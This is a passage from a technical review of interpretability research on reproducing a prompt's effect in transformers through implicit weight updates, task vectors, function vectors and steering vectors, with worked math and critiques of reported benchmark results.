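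Some methods lie between these extremes. Xiong and colleagues compute w and b in advance by averaging over sample queries, but they multiply w by the head's output for the new query, so the shift still adapts to it. The replay is approximate because the averages are not exact for any one query and the head's unprompted output replaces u'. When judging any such method, it helps to check which numbers were fixed before the query arrived.

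### A prompt as a change of weights

Another line of research describes the prompt's effect as a temporary change to the model's weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from a simplified layer in which the attention output goes straight into the MLP. Let a(x) be the attention output for token x without the context, and let d be the change that the context makes to it. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a matrix W. With the context, that product is W(a(x) + d). We can get the same product without the context if we replace W by

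W + (W d) a(x)ᵀ / |a(x)|²

We can check this by multiplying the new matrix by a(x). Since a(x)ᵀa(x) = |a(x)|², the result is W a(x) + W d, which equals W(a(x) + d). This works whenever a(x) isn't zero.

The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. Its output depends only on the part of the input that lies along a(x). Dherin and colleagues prove that this matrix has the smallest sum of squared entries of any that satisfy the equation.

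A matrix can meet the requirements of both queries, which a vector can't. Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged, and let u' serve as a(x). The update for query 1 turns W into the matrix with rows (0.4, 0) and (0.6, 1). This matrix takes (1, 0) to (0.4, 0.6), as query 1 requires, and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, as query 2 requires.

The new matrix gives the wrong output for a third query. If u' is (0.5, 0.5), w is 0.9 and b is (0, 0.1), the prompted head outputs (0.45, 0.55), while the new matrix gives (0.2, 0.8). The update is right for the token we calculated it from and happens to be right for query 2. Dherin and colleagues conclude more generally that no single fixed change of weights can represent a context exactly in an ordinary transformer.

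The softmax is largely responsible. Dherin and colleagues also work out the case of linear attention, which omits it and weights each value by the plain dot product of key and query vector. There the context adds

d = (sum of value × keyᵀ over the context) × query vector

The bracket is a matrix that doesn't depend on the reader, so in this simple case a prompt of any length reduces exactly to one fixed matrix per head. It doesn't reduce to one fixed vector, because the shift changes with the query vector. The softmax adds the factor w, which also differs between readers, so the fixed matrix is no longer exact.

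#### Skip connections and normalisation

In a real transformer, a skip connection carries a copy of the MLP's input around the MLP, and the model adds the MLP's output to this copy. Changing W corrects the MLP's output, but the copy still lacks d. Dherin and colleagues therefore add d to the MLP's final bias, a vector that the MLP adds to its output for every input. They compare this extra term to a steering vector.

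The comparison is apt, and it also shows that we don't have to change W. We could instead add d to the state immediately after attention, before the two paths divide, and both paths would then be right. The weight update and the added vector describe the same shift, which depends on the token.

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result in December 2025 to every position in the sequence, every layer, and the layer normalisation that standard models apply before the MLP. If f is the normalised input to the MLP without the context, and gᵢ is the corresponding input at position i with it, the update is

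W(gᵢ − f) fᵀ / |f|²

The bias absorbs the difference between the states before normalisation. Each position at each layer has its own update. Innocenti and Achour confirmed the formulas for only one step of generation, on small five-layer transformers they had trained to fit linear relationships from examples.

Many current models have no biases to which d could be added. For designs like Llama's, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, instead put d into the MLP's last matrix, using the same kind of rank-one update. For Gemma, which also normalises the MLP's output, they adjust the scale of that normalisation as well. They then correct a whole model from the bottom up. The embeddings are the same with and without the context, so the updated first layer produces the right state, which gives the second layer the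 right input, and so on to the top. Each layer needs its own update because matching the state at one layer doesn't keep it matched at later layers.

Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 1B with a prompt asking for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. Before each token, they recalculated the weights to absorb the prompt and everything written so far, then ran the model on the latest token alone. In 32-bit arithmetic, its most likely token always matched the prompted model's. In the less precise but commonly used 16-bit format, the tokens matched 87.5 per cent of the time, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100 per cent. They also tried updating only the last layer, which is another form of the trivial match. This should work in theory, but it failed because of rounding errors.

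#### What the equivalence explains

This exact match is easy to over-interpret, because the formula holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model that can't learn anything from its context. The match is a consequence of the architecture, as it is in Gao and Gao's exchange of cached keys and values. Dherin and colleagues call the updates implicit because the model never calculates them. A prompted model and an updated model give the same output by different computations.

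Each token added to the context produces an update, and Dherin and colleagues also write the sequence of updates as steps of gradient descent, the procedure that trains a model's weights. They concede that any sequence of additions can be written this way. In a simplified model with linear attention and specially chosen weights, the steps do match ordinary learning from the demonstrations. This proves that such a mechanism is possible, but whether large language models use it remains open.

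### Averaging the updates into a reusable one

Finding an update that changes with every token requires running the prompt, which is also the drawback of the trivial match. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) try to condense these updates into a fixed set that works without the prompt. They run the model on sample inputs with and without an instruction, appending the same answer in both cases, and record the change d at each token and layer.

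For each layer, the mean of these changes is the fixed vector closest to them in squared distance. Mazzawi and colleagues present this as a justification for steering with average differences, but it is a limited one. The mean is the closest fixed vector even when no fixed vector fits the changes well, and the calculation doesn't take the model's behaviour into account.

They also fit a fixed matrix M, by minimising

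sum over tokens of |M aᵢ − W dᵢ|²

where aᵢ is the attention output at token i without the instruction. The solution is unique only if the aᵢ span the whole space, which in a model like Llama-3.1-8B would take at least 4,096 tokens. With fewer, M can usually fit all of them perfectly, even if their shifts have nothing in common, so a good fit on a few samples says little about new inputs. Mazzawi and colleagues work upwards through the layers, and calculate each layer's changes with the corrections below it already in place.

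They tested the method on Gemma 3 1B, mostly with five or ten sample inputs:

| Task | Original model with the prompt | Altered model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Capital of a country | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up 32 invented entries | 100% | 91% |
| The same, with reworded questions | not reported | 42.7% |

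The updates must carry the arithmetic instruction, because the altered model sees only the digits, and it adds them under one set of updates and multiplies them under the other. The arithmetic score is somewhat inflated, since it is the best of ten training steps on a test set of 20 examples. The translation figures measure similarity in meaning, not the share of exact answers. Mazzawi and colleagues describe the patched model's results on translation and capitals as highly comparable to prompting, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 79.0 to 47.6 per cent on capitals. They also give no scores for the unaltered model without the instruction, so we can't calculate what fraction of the prompt's effect the updates recover.

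Another test used an instruction to rewrite toxic sentences politely. A classifier rated 90.5 per cent of the original sentences as toxic, compared with 6.7 per cent of the prompted model's versions and 6.2 per cent of the altered model's. But the altered model's versions kept less of the meaning, scoring 62.2 for similarity to reference rewrites, against 68.1 for the prompted model's.

The method changes matrices at every layer, and because Gemma's MLPs have no bias, even the mean shift has to go into a weight matrix. The results therefore show how closely a replacement much more flexible than a constant vector can reproduce the prompt's effect. None of these tests isolates the effect of a constant vector.

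The method works worst on the invented dictionaries. The prompt listed keys with arbitrary values, and Mazzawi and colleagues fitted the updates on questions with a few fixed wordings, such as "the value of" a key "is". Rewording the questions lowered accuracy from 100 to 83.3 per cent with four entries, and from 91 to 42.7 per cent with 32. They attribute the drop to overfitting, with the fitted matrices tying the stored values to the attention outputs that particular wordings produce. A model with the dictionary still in its cache can compare each question with the stored keys, however the user phrases it.

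## Extracting a vector from a prompt and injecting it at one layer

Mazzawi and colleagues' averaged corrections change weight matrices at every layer. Two research groups had independently reported a much simpler method in October 2023. They replaced a prompt of demonstrations with one vector, taken from the prompt and injected at one layer.

The hidden state at the end of such a prompt holds information about the demonstrated task, the particular query and the format of the text, along with much else that nearly all hidden states share. A reusable vector should keep only the task information, and the extraction methods differ mainly in how they remove the rest.

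### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, read the vector from the arrow at the end of the prompt. For antonyms, their recipe works like this:

1. Write a prompt with demonstrations such as "happy->sad" and "tall->short". End it with a dummy query, such as "early->", that is unrelated to the real queries.
2. Run the model and save the last arrow's hidden state at layer L. This is the task vector.
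3. Run the model on a real query alone, such as "hot->", and overwrite the arrow's hidden state at layer L with the task vector.
4. Let the layers above run normally and read the answer.
5. Repeat for different values of L on a development set and keep the best one.

Overwriting the arrow's state discards all the information about "hot" that it accumulated in the first L layers. The layers above have to retrieve the word again, by attending to its keys and values, and apply the task to it. If L is among the lowest layers, the arrow's state doesn't yet encode the task from the demonstrations. If L is the last layer, no attention remains to retrieve the query, so the model would output the dummy's antonym, "late", for every query. Accuracy should therefore peak somewhere in the middle. Hendel and colleagues found that it did, at a similar layer in LLaMA models with 32, 40 and 60 layers.

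"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 tasks with one-token answers. The task vector preserved about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that the models reached with demonstrations. On antonyms, LLaMA 13B scored 19 per cent with the bare query, 74 per cent with the task vector and 80 per cent with demonstrations, so the vector recovered 90 per cent of the gain from demonstrations.

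To test whether the layers above L still rely on the demonstrations, Hendel and colleagues kept one task's demonstrations in the prompt and injected another task's vector. When the demonstrations put verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task that added "-ing", the model produced the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the output matched the vector's task 77 and 78 per cent of the time. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the output depends mainly on the vector and very little on the demonstrations. But replacing the arrow's state also changes its query vectors in the layers above L, which changes what attention retrieves from the demonstrations. Those layers may normally use the demonstrations and stop only because the vector was swapped.

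### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from the outputs of attention heads, since only attention can move information from the demonstrations to the last token:

1. Run the model on 100 prompts with ten demonstrations of the task each. For every attention head, average the output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in other prompts, so that the demonstrations no longer show a task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Do this for every head and average the results over many tasks.
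3. Keep the heads with the largest average rise. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of 448.
4. Sum these heads' average outputs for the task of interest. The sum is the function vector.
5. Add it to the last token's hidden state at one layer, about a third of the way up (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J).

The recipe uses the same heads for every task, and only their average outputs are specific to antonyms. These heads attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations, which fits Gao and Gao's finding that the label tokens' values encode the labels. The heads are in different layers, but the recipe adds all their outputs at one layer. This can work because every layer writes to the same residual stream.

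Todd and colleagues also tried averaging the last token's whole hidden state over antonym prompts. Adding this average at layer 12 of GPT-J produced the right antonym for 24.3 per cent of queries without examples, compared with 48.2 per cent for the function vector added at layer 9. Across six tasks, the mean score was 5.5 per cent with neither vector, 9.5 with the averaged state and 57.5 with the function vector. The averaged state may have done badly because it includes everything that hidden states have in common, so adding it to the token's own hidden state doubles that shared part. Hendel and colleagues avoid this by replacing the hidden state instead of adding to it.

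The six-task scores count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so the prompted score is 100 per cent by construction. The function vector's recovered fraction is 0.55. In Llama 2 70B, the vector raised the score from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent, a recovered fraction of 0.82. We can't rank the two methods by comparing these figures with those of Hendel and colleagues, because the models, prompt formats and selection of queries all differ.

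A single function vector v produces antonyms in both directions, from "big" to "small" and from "small" to "big", so it must change what the later layers compute. If it simply moved one word's embedding to another's, adding v twice to "big" would give "big" again, so 2v = 0 and v would have to be zero. Consistent with this, Todd and colleagues found that the vector's effect fell almost to zero when they added it in the last few layers.

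The antonym vector also works in text unlike the original prompts. When GPT-J continued the text 'The word "x", means', with a query word in place of x, it produced an antonym within five tokens 1.5 per cent of the time. Adding the vector to the last token of the text and to each generated token raised this to 55.2 per cent.

### The heads that carry few-shot learning

If function vectors capture how a model normally uses demonstrations, disabling the heads they come from should damage few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Many researchers had considered induction heads the main mechanism of in-context learning.

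Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average over the whole dataset, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Because some heads score highly on both measures, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test for each kind, leaving active any heads that were also in the top 2 per cent of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then lowered accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still lowered it substantially.

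This supports extracting the vector from these heads when the prompt consists of demonstrations, but it may not hold for other long prompts. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of ordinary text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, this improvement depended more on induction heads than on the heads used to extract the vector, although the difference shrank as models grew. A function vector may therefore miss some of what a long document contributes, such as names and phrases for the model to copy.

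### Difference in means

The most common steering vector removes unwanted content by subtraction:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in the target behaviour, such as two contrasting answers, or the same query with and without a prompt.
2. Run the model on both texts and read the hidden states at one layer, at corresponding tokens.
3. Subtract one state from the other and average the differences over all pairs.
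4. Multiply the result by a strength and add it at that layer to every token to steer.

If the texts in each pair differ only in whether the prompt is present, the average difference between their activations is the average shift the prompt causes. For antonyms, we could record the activation at the arrow after "hot" with and without the demonstrations, do the same for many other words, and average the differences.

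The subtraction matters in practice. When Turner and colleagues added the state for "Love" without subtracting the one for "Hate", GPT-2-XL's completion stayed hostile.

### Vectors at every layer

Later recipes gave up the restriction to one layer. According to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), combining hidden states from several layers and several arrows improves task vectors. Liu and colleagues' in-context vectors go further and steer the whole model. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, describe how to make and use them:

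1. Write pairs of texts with and without the target behaviour. For antonyms, the positive text might give "cold" as the answer to "hot", and the negative text a random string.
2. Read the hidden states for both texts at every layer and subtract.
3. At each layer, take the principal direction of the differences, the single direction that accounts for most of them.
4. Add each layer's vector, times a strength, to the hidden state of every token at that layer.

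Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, adjust the injection separately at each layer:

1. Run the model on each demonstration separately. At the last token, save the output of the attention and the output of the MLP at every layer.
2. Average these outputs over the demonstrations, which gives two vectors per layer.
3. When the model reads a new query, replace each attention output with β times itself plus λ times the saved average. Do the same for the MLP outputs, with a separate β and λ. Apply this to every token at every layer.
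4. Train the β's and λ's on the demonstrations, so that the model gives the correct labels a high probability.

A model with 32 layers needs only 128 trained numbers. Multiplying the existing output by β and adding a vector resembles w u' + b, the exact formula for a head that reads a prompt. But w varies with the head and the query, whereas β is the same for all heads in a layer and for every query.

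Li and colleagues tested their method on Llama 2 7B with nine text classification tasks, usually using five demonstrations per class. Mean accuracy was 75.1 per cent with their method, compared with 76.4 per cent with the demonstrations in the prompt and 58.1 per cent without demonstrations. Task vectors reached 66.2 per cent, and an adapted version of in-context vectors reached 64.4 per cent.

The average scores with demonstrations (76.4 per cent) and with the method (75.1 per cent) are close partly because of one task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones. On that task, the model scored 73.8 per cent with the method and 52.6 with demonstrations. Without it, the averages are 59.0 per cent with the bare query, 79.3 with demonstrations and 75.3 with the method. The fraction of the demonstrations' gain over the bare query that the method recovers then falls from 0.93 to 0.80.

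It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the saved vectors. When Li and colleagues extracted the vectors from demonstrations with random labels, mean accuracy fell only to 74.4 per cent, but when they trained the β's and λ's with random labels, it fell to 46.9 per cent. The model thus learns which label belongs to which input mainly through training. The vectors still matter, since replacing them with noise lowered accuracy to 34.6 per cent.

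### Choosing where to inject

The best layer depends on what the vector has to change. Turner and colleagues added a "weddings" vector at different layers of the 48-layer GPT-2-XL. It worked even at the first layer and became weaker after about layer 6. At its best, around layer 6, more than 90 per cent of completions mentioned weddings. A vector for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23. Based on a few examples, Turner and colleagues suggest that more abstract targets need later layers. When Li and colleagues limited their method to a third of the layers, accuracy was 58.2 per cent for the early third, 64.1 per cent for the middle third and 64.0 per cent for the late third, compared with 75.1 per cent for all layers.

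Researchers inject task and function vectors at the last token because the model predicts the answer from that token's state. Turner and colleagues injected theirs starting at the first token. They found that steering later tokens had a stronger effect, but changing the last one reliably broke the syntax. This difference may depend on where the vectors come from. A task vector comes from a token where the model is about to produce an answer, while Turner and colleagues' vectors usually come from words such as "Anger", where no answer is expected. In Li and colleagues' tests, steering only the last token gave 66.8 per cent, and steering only the first gave 62.1 per cent.

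Within a layer, we can add the vector before or after the MLP. If a is the token's state after attention, the layer's output is

before the MLP: a + v + MLP(a + v)

after the MLP: a + MLP(a) + v

Adding v before a layer's MLP instead of after it changes the layer's output by MLP(a + v) − MLP(a), which varies from token to token. Adding v after the MLP is the same as adding it at the input of the next layer, so the choice directly affects only one MLP.

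The component whose output supplies the vector can matter more. Li and colleagues' method scored 67.0 per cent with only attention outputs, 70.3 with only MLP outputs, and 56.8 with whole hidden states, which was slightly below the score with no vector. Li and colleagues suspect that the hidden states did badly because additions at every layer accumulate and make training harder, a problem that would not affect a vector injected once.

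### How many prompts to average

Averaging hidden states over many prompts shrinks the parts that vary from prompt to prompt. If the query-specific parts of n hidden states are independent and have a mean of zero, their average is about 1/√n of their usual size, so averaging over 100 prompts reduces them to about a tenth. Hendel and colleagues used one prompt per vector, but found that vectors from different prompts for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes averaging over several prompts as the usual practice, and *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) uses 100 prompts with 60 demonstrations each. Adding prompts can't remove what they all have in common, such as a question-and-answer format. Removing these shared features requires subtraction or selecting particular attention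 heads.

### Is a steering vector just an inserted word?

Turner and colleagues tested whether adding the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" in GPT-2-XL works simply because it inserts the word "Anger" into the text. Normally, they read the difference just before layer 20, multiplied it by ten and added it at the same place, which made the completions angry. When they instead added ten times the difference between the two words' raw embeddings at layer 20, the completions became at most slightly angrier. With a difference read just before layer 2, they were noticeably angrier, though some were friendly, and the effect was still weaker than with the normal vector.

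Turner and colleagues conclude that the layers below 20 do most of the processing that turns the word into a vector that can steer the model. This is plausible, but the vectors also differed in magnitude. Hidden states are much smaller in the earliest layers, with a large jump between the embeddings and layer 2, so the embedding difference, even multiplied by ten, may have been too small to have an effect at layer 20. Scaling all the vectors to the same magnitude would have distinguished these explanations. Turner and colleagues also judged this test by reading sample completions and did not count how many were angry.

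A second, quantitative test measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on sentences about weddings and on other sentences. The steering vector multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on the wedding sentences and by 0.994 on the others. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence multiplied it by 0.890 on the wedding sentences and by 1.132 on the others. The two methods helped about equally on the wedding sentences, but the inserted word made the model worse at predicting the others. A bare word is an odd prompt, so a natural sentence about weddings might have done less harm.

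### How well the recipes transfer

Brumley and colleagues compared function vectors and in-context vectors on the same tasks, mainly with Llama 2-Chat 7B. They added function vectors at layer 11 and in-context vectors at all 32 layers. Function vectors did better on all four tasks that required a specific answer: antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capitalising a word. On the capitalising task, the model scored 28.8 per cent without steering, 97.1 per cent with the function vector and 66.5 per cent with the in-context vector. When the contrast pairs were formatted differently, the model scored only 25.9 per cent with the in-context vector.

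The ranking reversed for changes of tone. When the task was to turn a negative review into a positive text, 23.8 per cent of outputs were positive without steering, 15.4 per cent with a function vector and 86.5 per cent with an in-context vector. But the in-context vector also made the text much more repetitive, and Brumley and colleagues excluded the most repetitive outputs from the score. A different format for the contrast pairs gave more fluent text but a weaker effect.

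The comparison slightly favours in-context vectors, because Brumley and colleagues tuned the strength of those vectors but not of function vectors. When they tried to tune function vectors, the model produced incoherent text. The choice of layer also accounts for part of the gap. Adding function vectors at two middle layers improved results on tasks that change tone by up to 21 per cent, though adding them at several layers worsened results on tasks that need a specific answer.

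The original papers each tested a handful of models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried function and task vectors on many more, as part of a study that covered up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. For each combination of model and task, they compared the best accuracy with a vector to the accuracy with five demonstrations. The table gives the share of combinations in which the vector reached a given fraction of the five-shot accuracy:

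| Method | 50% of five-shot accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures overstate how well the vectors work. Da Silva and colleagues don't subtract the accuracy a model reaches without demonstrations, so a model that already reaches half its five-shot accuracy unaided can meet the lowest threshold with a vector that does nothing. They also report the best result from their search, which for function vectors in a 32-layer model covers up to 2,048 combinations of layer, strength and number of heads, all scored on the same 50 word pairs. Even so, in about a quarter of the combinations no function vector reached half the five-shot accuracy.

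The default settings often failed because the assumptions behind them didn't hold. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the function vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. Translation from English into other languages also tended to need more heads than other tasks. The best layer varied widely, and some models didn't respond at any layer. Changing the strength improved function vectors in many models, though Brumley and colleagues had found that it didn't help in one.

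Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern linking their results to the number of layers and heads, the vocabulary, the type of attention or other features of the architecture. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models they tested with 13 billion parameters or more. Training a model to follow instructions tended to improve function vectors but made task vectors worse. A method that works on one model therefore has to be tuned and tested again on the next, even when the two are closely related.

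A good average for one model can also hide failures on individual queries. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that vectors with a positive average effect often have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. They can also stop working when the prompt around the query changes. A vector that replaces a prompt has to keep working through such changes if users phrase their questions freely.

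## Testing whether a task fits in one vector

Da Silva and colleagues found nothing in a model's architecture that predicts how well a vector will work on it. The kind of task is a better guide. Dong, Jiang and colleagues conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an injected task vector acts as a single demonstration, blended from all the demonstrations in the original prompt. If so, the vector should fail on tasks that the model can't do from one demonstration.

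### A single blended demonstration

Dong and colleagues derive this limit in a simplified transformer with linear attention, which omits the softmax. Each demonstration consists of an input vector x and an output vector y, and the same unknown matrix turns every x into its y. One attention layer can estimate that matrix, up to a scaling factor, by

W' = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + …

with one term per demonstration. It then answers a new query x with W'x.

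The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of terms, each a column vector times a row vector, that add up to it. Ten demonstrations can produce a matrix of rank ten. A task vector supplies only one weighted sum of the inputs, x̄ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, and one of the outputs, ȳ, with the same weights. The estimated matrix is then ȳx̄ᵀ, which has rank one, so the answer to every query is a multiple of ȳ.

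A task that works in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter, needs a matrix of rank higher than one. Let (1, 0) stand for "a" and (0, 1) for "A". The demonstrations "a->A" and "A->a" add up to the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the two entries of any vector and has rank two. If we instead average the demonstrations, x̄ and ȳ are both (0.5, 0.5), and all four entries of ȳx̄ᵀ are 0.25. This matrix turns both "a" and "A" into (0.25, 0.25), which is equally close to both letters.

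Other weights can't make the exchange exact. Every output of a rank-one matrix lies on one line, so if the matrix turns x into y and y into x, both lie on that line and y = kx for some number k. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by k² and must return x, so k is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore exchange two vectors only if they are equal or opposite.

### Two-way tasks in a real model

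Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. They ran each task forwards, backwards, and in a mixture such as "a->A, B->b", where the model has to work out the direction from the query. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the prompt, then with the task vector:

| Task | Forwards | Backwards | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
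| English to French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |
| English to Spanish | 92 / 88 | 89 / 75 | 64 / 43 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| Present to past tense | 98 / 91 | 99 / 96 | 52 / 33 |
| Singular to plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |

On the mixed case task, the model could still produce the right letter with the task vector, but its choice of case was close to chance. The vector did much better on two other two-way tasks, copying letters (98 per cent, against 100 with the prompt) and antonyms (73 against 83). Dong and colleagues count these as the two exceptions that the theory allows, treating antonyms as a reversal of sign.

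The case task gives the clearest evidence, because the prompt works perfectly on it. On the past tense task, the vector reached 33 per cent accuracy, but we can't attribute that low score to the vector alone, because mixing the directions also lowered the prompt's accuracy from 98 to 52 per cent.

The proofs cover only linear attention. Dong and colleagues prove that when a linear-attention transformer with restricted weights learns random linear problems, the training objective has stationary points at which the arrows hold blended demonstrations. Small models they trained learned weights of this form, and a task vector in them worked about as well as one demonstration. They observed a similar flow of information in a real language model, where the last arrow drew on the outputs of all the demonstrations at layer 12, just before the layer where injection worked best. This is consistent with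 blending, but it doesn't establish that the layers above apply a rank-one map.

Taken literally, the rank-one limit would also rule out tasks on which task vectors succeed. If every answer is a multiple of one vector, the model can't turn 26 small letters into 26 different capitals, yet Llama-7B did so 91 per cent of the time. The model's weights already map small letters to capitals, and the vector only has to select that operation. The limit could still apply to the selection. A simpler explanation fits the errors equally well. A vector averaged over both kinds of demonstration may trigger both operations without indicating which one the query needs. Antonyms avoid this problem because the same operation works in both directions.

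Dong and colleagues' results on Llama-13B give the conjecture mixed support. On two-way tasks, the model scored 50.7 per cent with a task vector and no demonstrations, between its scores with one real demonstration (44.8) and two (56.5). But on one-way grammatical tasks, it scored 85.2 per cent with the vector and only 56.2 with one demonstration, so a vector that blends many demonstrations can work much better than a single real one. Dong and colleagues also injected a different vector at every arrow of a prompt with four demonstrations, which should raise the rank. This increased accuracy on two-way tasks only slightly, from 70.4 per cent with one vector to 72.5.

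### Same letters, different tasks

Xiong and colleagues compared several replacements for a prompt of eight demonstrations, using four models and eight tasks. Three of the tasks use a random sequence of 5 to 12 letters between "a" and "h" as input. The model has to capitalize the letters, reverse their order, or keep only the first occurrence of each. An answer with even one wrong letter counts as wrong.

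These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen3-8B:

| Task | No demonstrations | Prompt | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase | 0 | 100 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100 |
| Reverse | 0 | 67.2 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 |
| Remove duplicates | 0 | 76.6 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| English to French | 0 | 68.8 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 |
| Singular to plural | 0 | 82.8 | 64.8 | 53.9 | 75.0 |
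| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.8 | 90.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 |

The inputs for uppercase and reversal have the same length and vocabulary, so the strict scoring can't explain the gap between 94.5 and 9.4 per cent. To write capitals, the model applies the same operation to each letter in turn. To reverse the sequence, it has to find the last letter, then the one before it, and so on, which requires a different lookup for every token of the answer.

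Removing duplicates seems to need similar bookkeeping, yet a function vector recovered about three quarters of the prompt's effect. The average over ten random sets of demonstrations was 55.8 per cent, so the result didn't depend on a lucky choice of set. But the function vector scored only 16.4 per cent on Qwen3-4B and 2.3 per cent on both Llama models. The prompt was also less effective on those models, at 24 to 38 per cent. Whether a task fits in one vector depends partly on what the model can already do, so a failure on one model doesn't prove that the task is too complex for any vector.

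On Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics accuracy was 37.9 per cent without demonstrations, 80.1 per cent with them and 41.3 per cent with a task vector. Some of the gain from demonstrations probably comes from teaching the model the answer format, because every demonstration ends with "The answer is" and a number, and the scoring program reads only what follows that phrase. Even if much of the gain comes from the format, the task vector reproduced little of it.

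### An operator that adapts to the query

The last column of the table shows Xiong and colleagues' own method, the task operator, which applies the identity u = w u' + b in every head at every layer. They average w and b over 32 sample queries. Each token of the fixed template, such as "Output:", gets its own averages, while all tokens of the query's content share one set and all tokens of the answer share another. The stored averages are fixed, but the shift still adapts to each new query because w multiplies that query's own head output.

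On Qwen3-8B, the operator recovered 90 per cent of the prompt's effect on reversing sequences and 86 per cent on removing duplicates. But the operator doesn't always copy the prompt's behaviour. Llama-3.2-3B reversed 31 per cent of the sequences with the operator and 22 per cent with the prompt.

The operator is also much larger than a steering vector and acts on many more layers and tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, one set of averages contains 32 × (32 + 4,096) = 132,096 numbers, about 32 times as many as a vector for one layer, and the operator needs a set for every kind of token. Its success could therefore come from adapting to the query, from correcting every layer, or from acting on tokens that a task vector doesn't change. To distinguish between these explanations, Xiong and colleagues removed parts of the operator in Qwen3-4B.

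They first varied which tokens it corrected:

| Tokens corrected | English to French | Reverse | Remove duplicates | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 67.2 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 79.6 |
| Template and query content | 66.4 | 18.0 | 2.3 | 77.3 |
| Template and answer | 67.2 | 8.6 | 10.9 | 85.4 |
| All three | 67.2 | 39.1 | 17.2 | 86.2 |
| Prompt, for comparison | 69.5 | 43.8 | 24.2 | 89.4 |

For translating a word, correcting the template was enough. Reversal also needed corrections to the query's letters and to the answer, and neither addition helped much without the other. One possible reason is that the prompt changes both how the model encodes each letter's position as it reads and how it uses those positions as it writes. For removing duplicates, the answer tokens mattered most, which makes sense because the model has to check each letter against the ones it has already written. A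 vector injected once at the end of the prompt can affect the answer tokens only indirectly.

### Why constant shifts fail where task vectors work

Xiong and colleagues tested the operator's two parts separately, correcting only the template tokens. Constant shifts alone and scaling by w alone both scored zero on the five word and sequence tasks. On GSM8K, constant shifts lowered accuracy from 74.5 per cent to 34.9 per cent. Yet task vectors, which are also fixed in advance, scored 92.2 per cent on the uppercase task in the same model.

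The main difference is that a task vector overwrites a state. In the notation of the operator, overwriting multiplies the old state by zero and then adds a fixed vector, so it includes a scaling as well as a shift. A constant shift leaves the old output in place. Suppose w and b are the same for every query, and let ū' be the average of u'. The average shift is then b − (1 − w)ū'. If we add it to u' and subtract the correct output, w u' + b, the remaining error is

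(1 − w)(u' − ū')

If w is 0.1, nine tenths of the difference between this query's u' and the average remains as an error, because the prompt would have shrunk that difference to a tenth of its size. Overwriting removes the difference completely, along with useful information about the query.

But addition can also work at only one layer, as the function vectors' success on uppercase shows. Applying the constant shifts at one layer at a time would show how much of their failure comes from errors that build up across layers. The experiment is evidence against applying constant shifts at every layer at once, but it provides little evidence about adding one vector at one layer.

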